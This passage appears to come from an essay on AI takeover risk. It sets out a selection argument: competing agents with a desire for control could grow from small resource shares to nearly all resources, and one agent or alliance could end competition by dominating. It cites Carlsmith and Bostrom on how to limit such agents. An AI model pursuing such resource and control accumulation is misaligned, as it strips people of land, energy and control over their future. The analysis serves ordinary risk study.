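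Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would probably require people to prevent or limit competition from locust-like agents. Bostrom also thinks competition needs some control, but Carlsmith puts more weight on the dangers of that control. An authority strong enough to stop anyone from creating such agents could become tyrannical, or end growth and discovery.

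### A claim about populations

If the selection argument is sound, it doesn't matter much whether any particular training run produces a desire for control. Agents with that desire could start with 1 per cent of resources, or appear later as other agents' goals drifted, and still end up with nearly all of them. If only some developers removed the desire from their systems, they would delay this outcome but not prevent it.

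But the argument is also of little use for predicting what the next AI system will want, because it concerns what happens to a whole population of agents if competition continues for long enough. In the growth example, 500 periods would take five centuries if each lasted a year, but less than ten years if each lasted a week. One agent or alliance could also end the process early by becoming strong enough to stop the others from competing.

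People could lose control of their future long before selection had much effect on agents' final goals. A patient paperclip maximiser reinvests as much as a control-maximiser and has just as little reason to leave resources for people. While both are still growing, it makes no difference to people who need land and energy which one is ahead.
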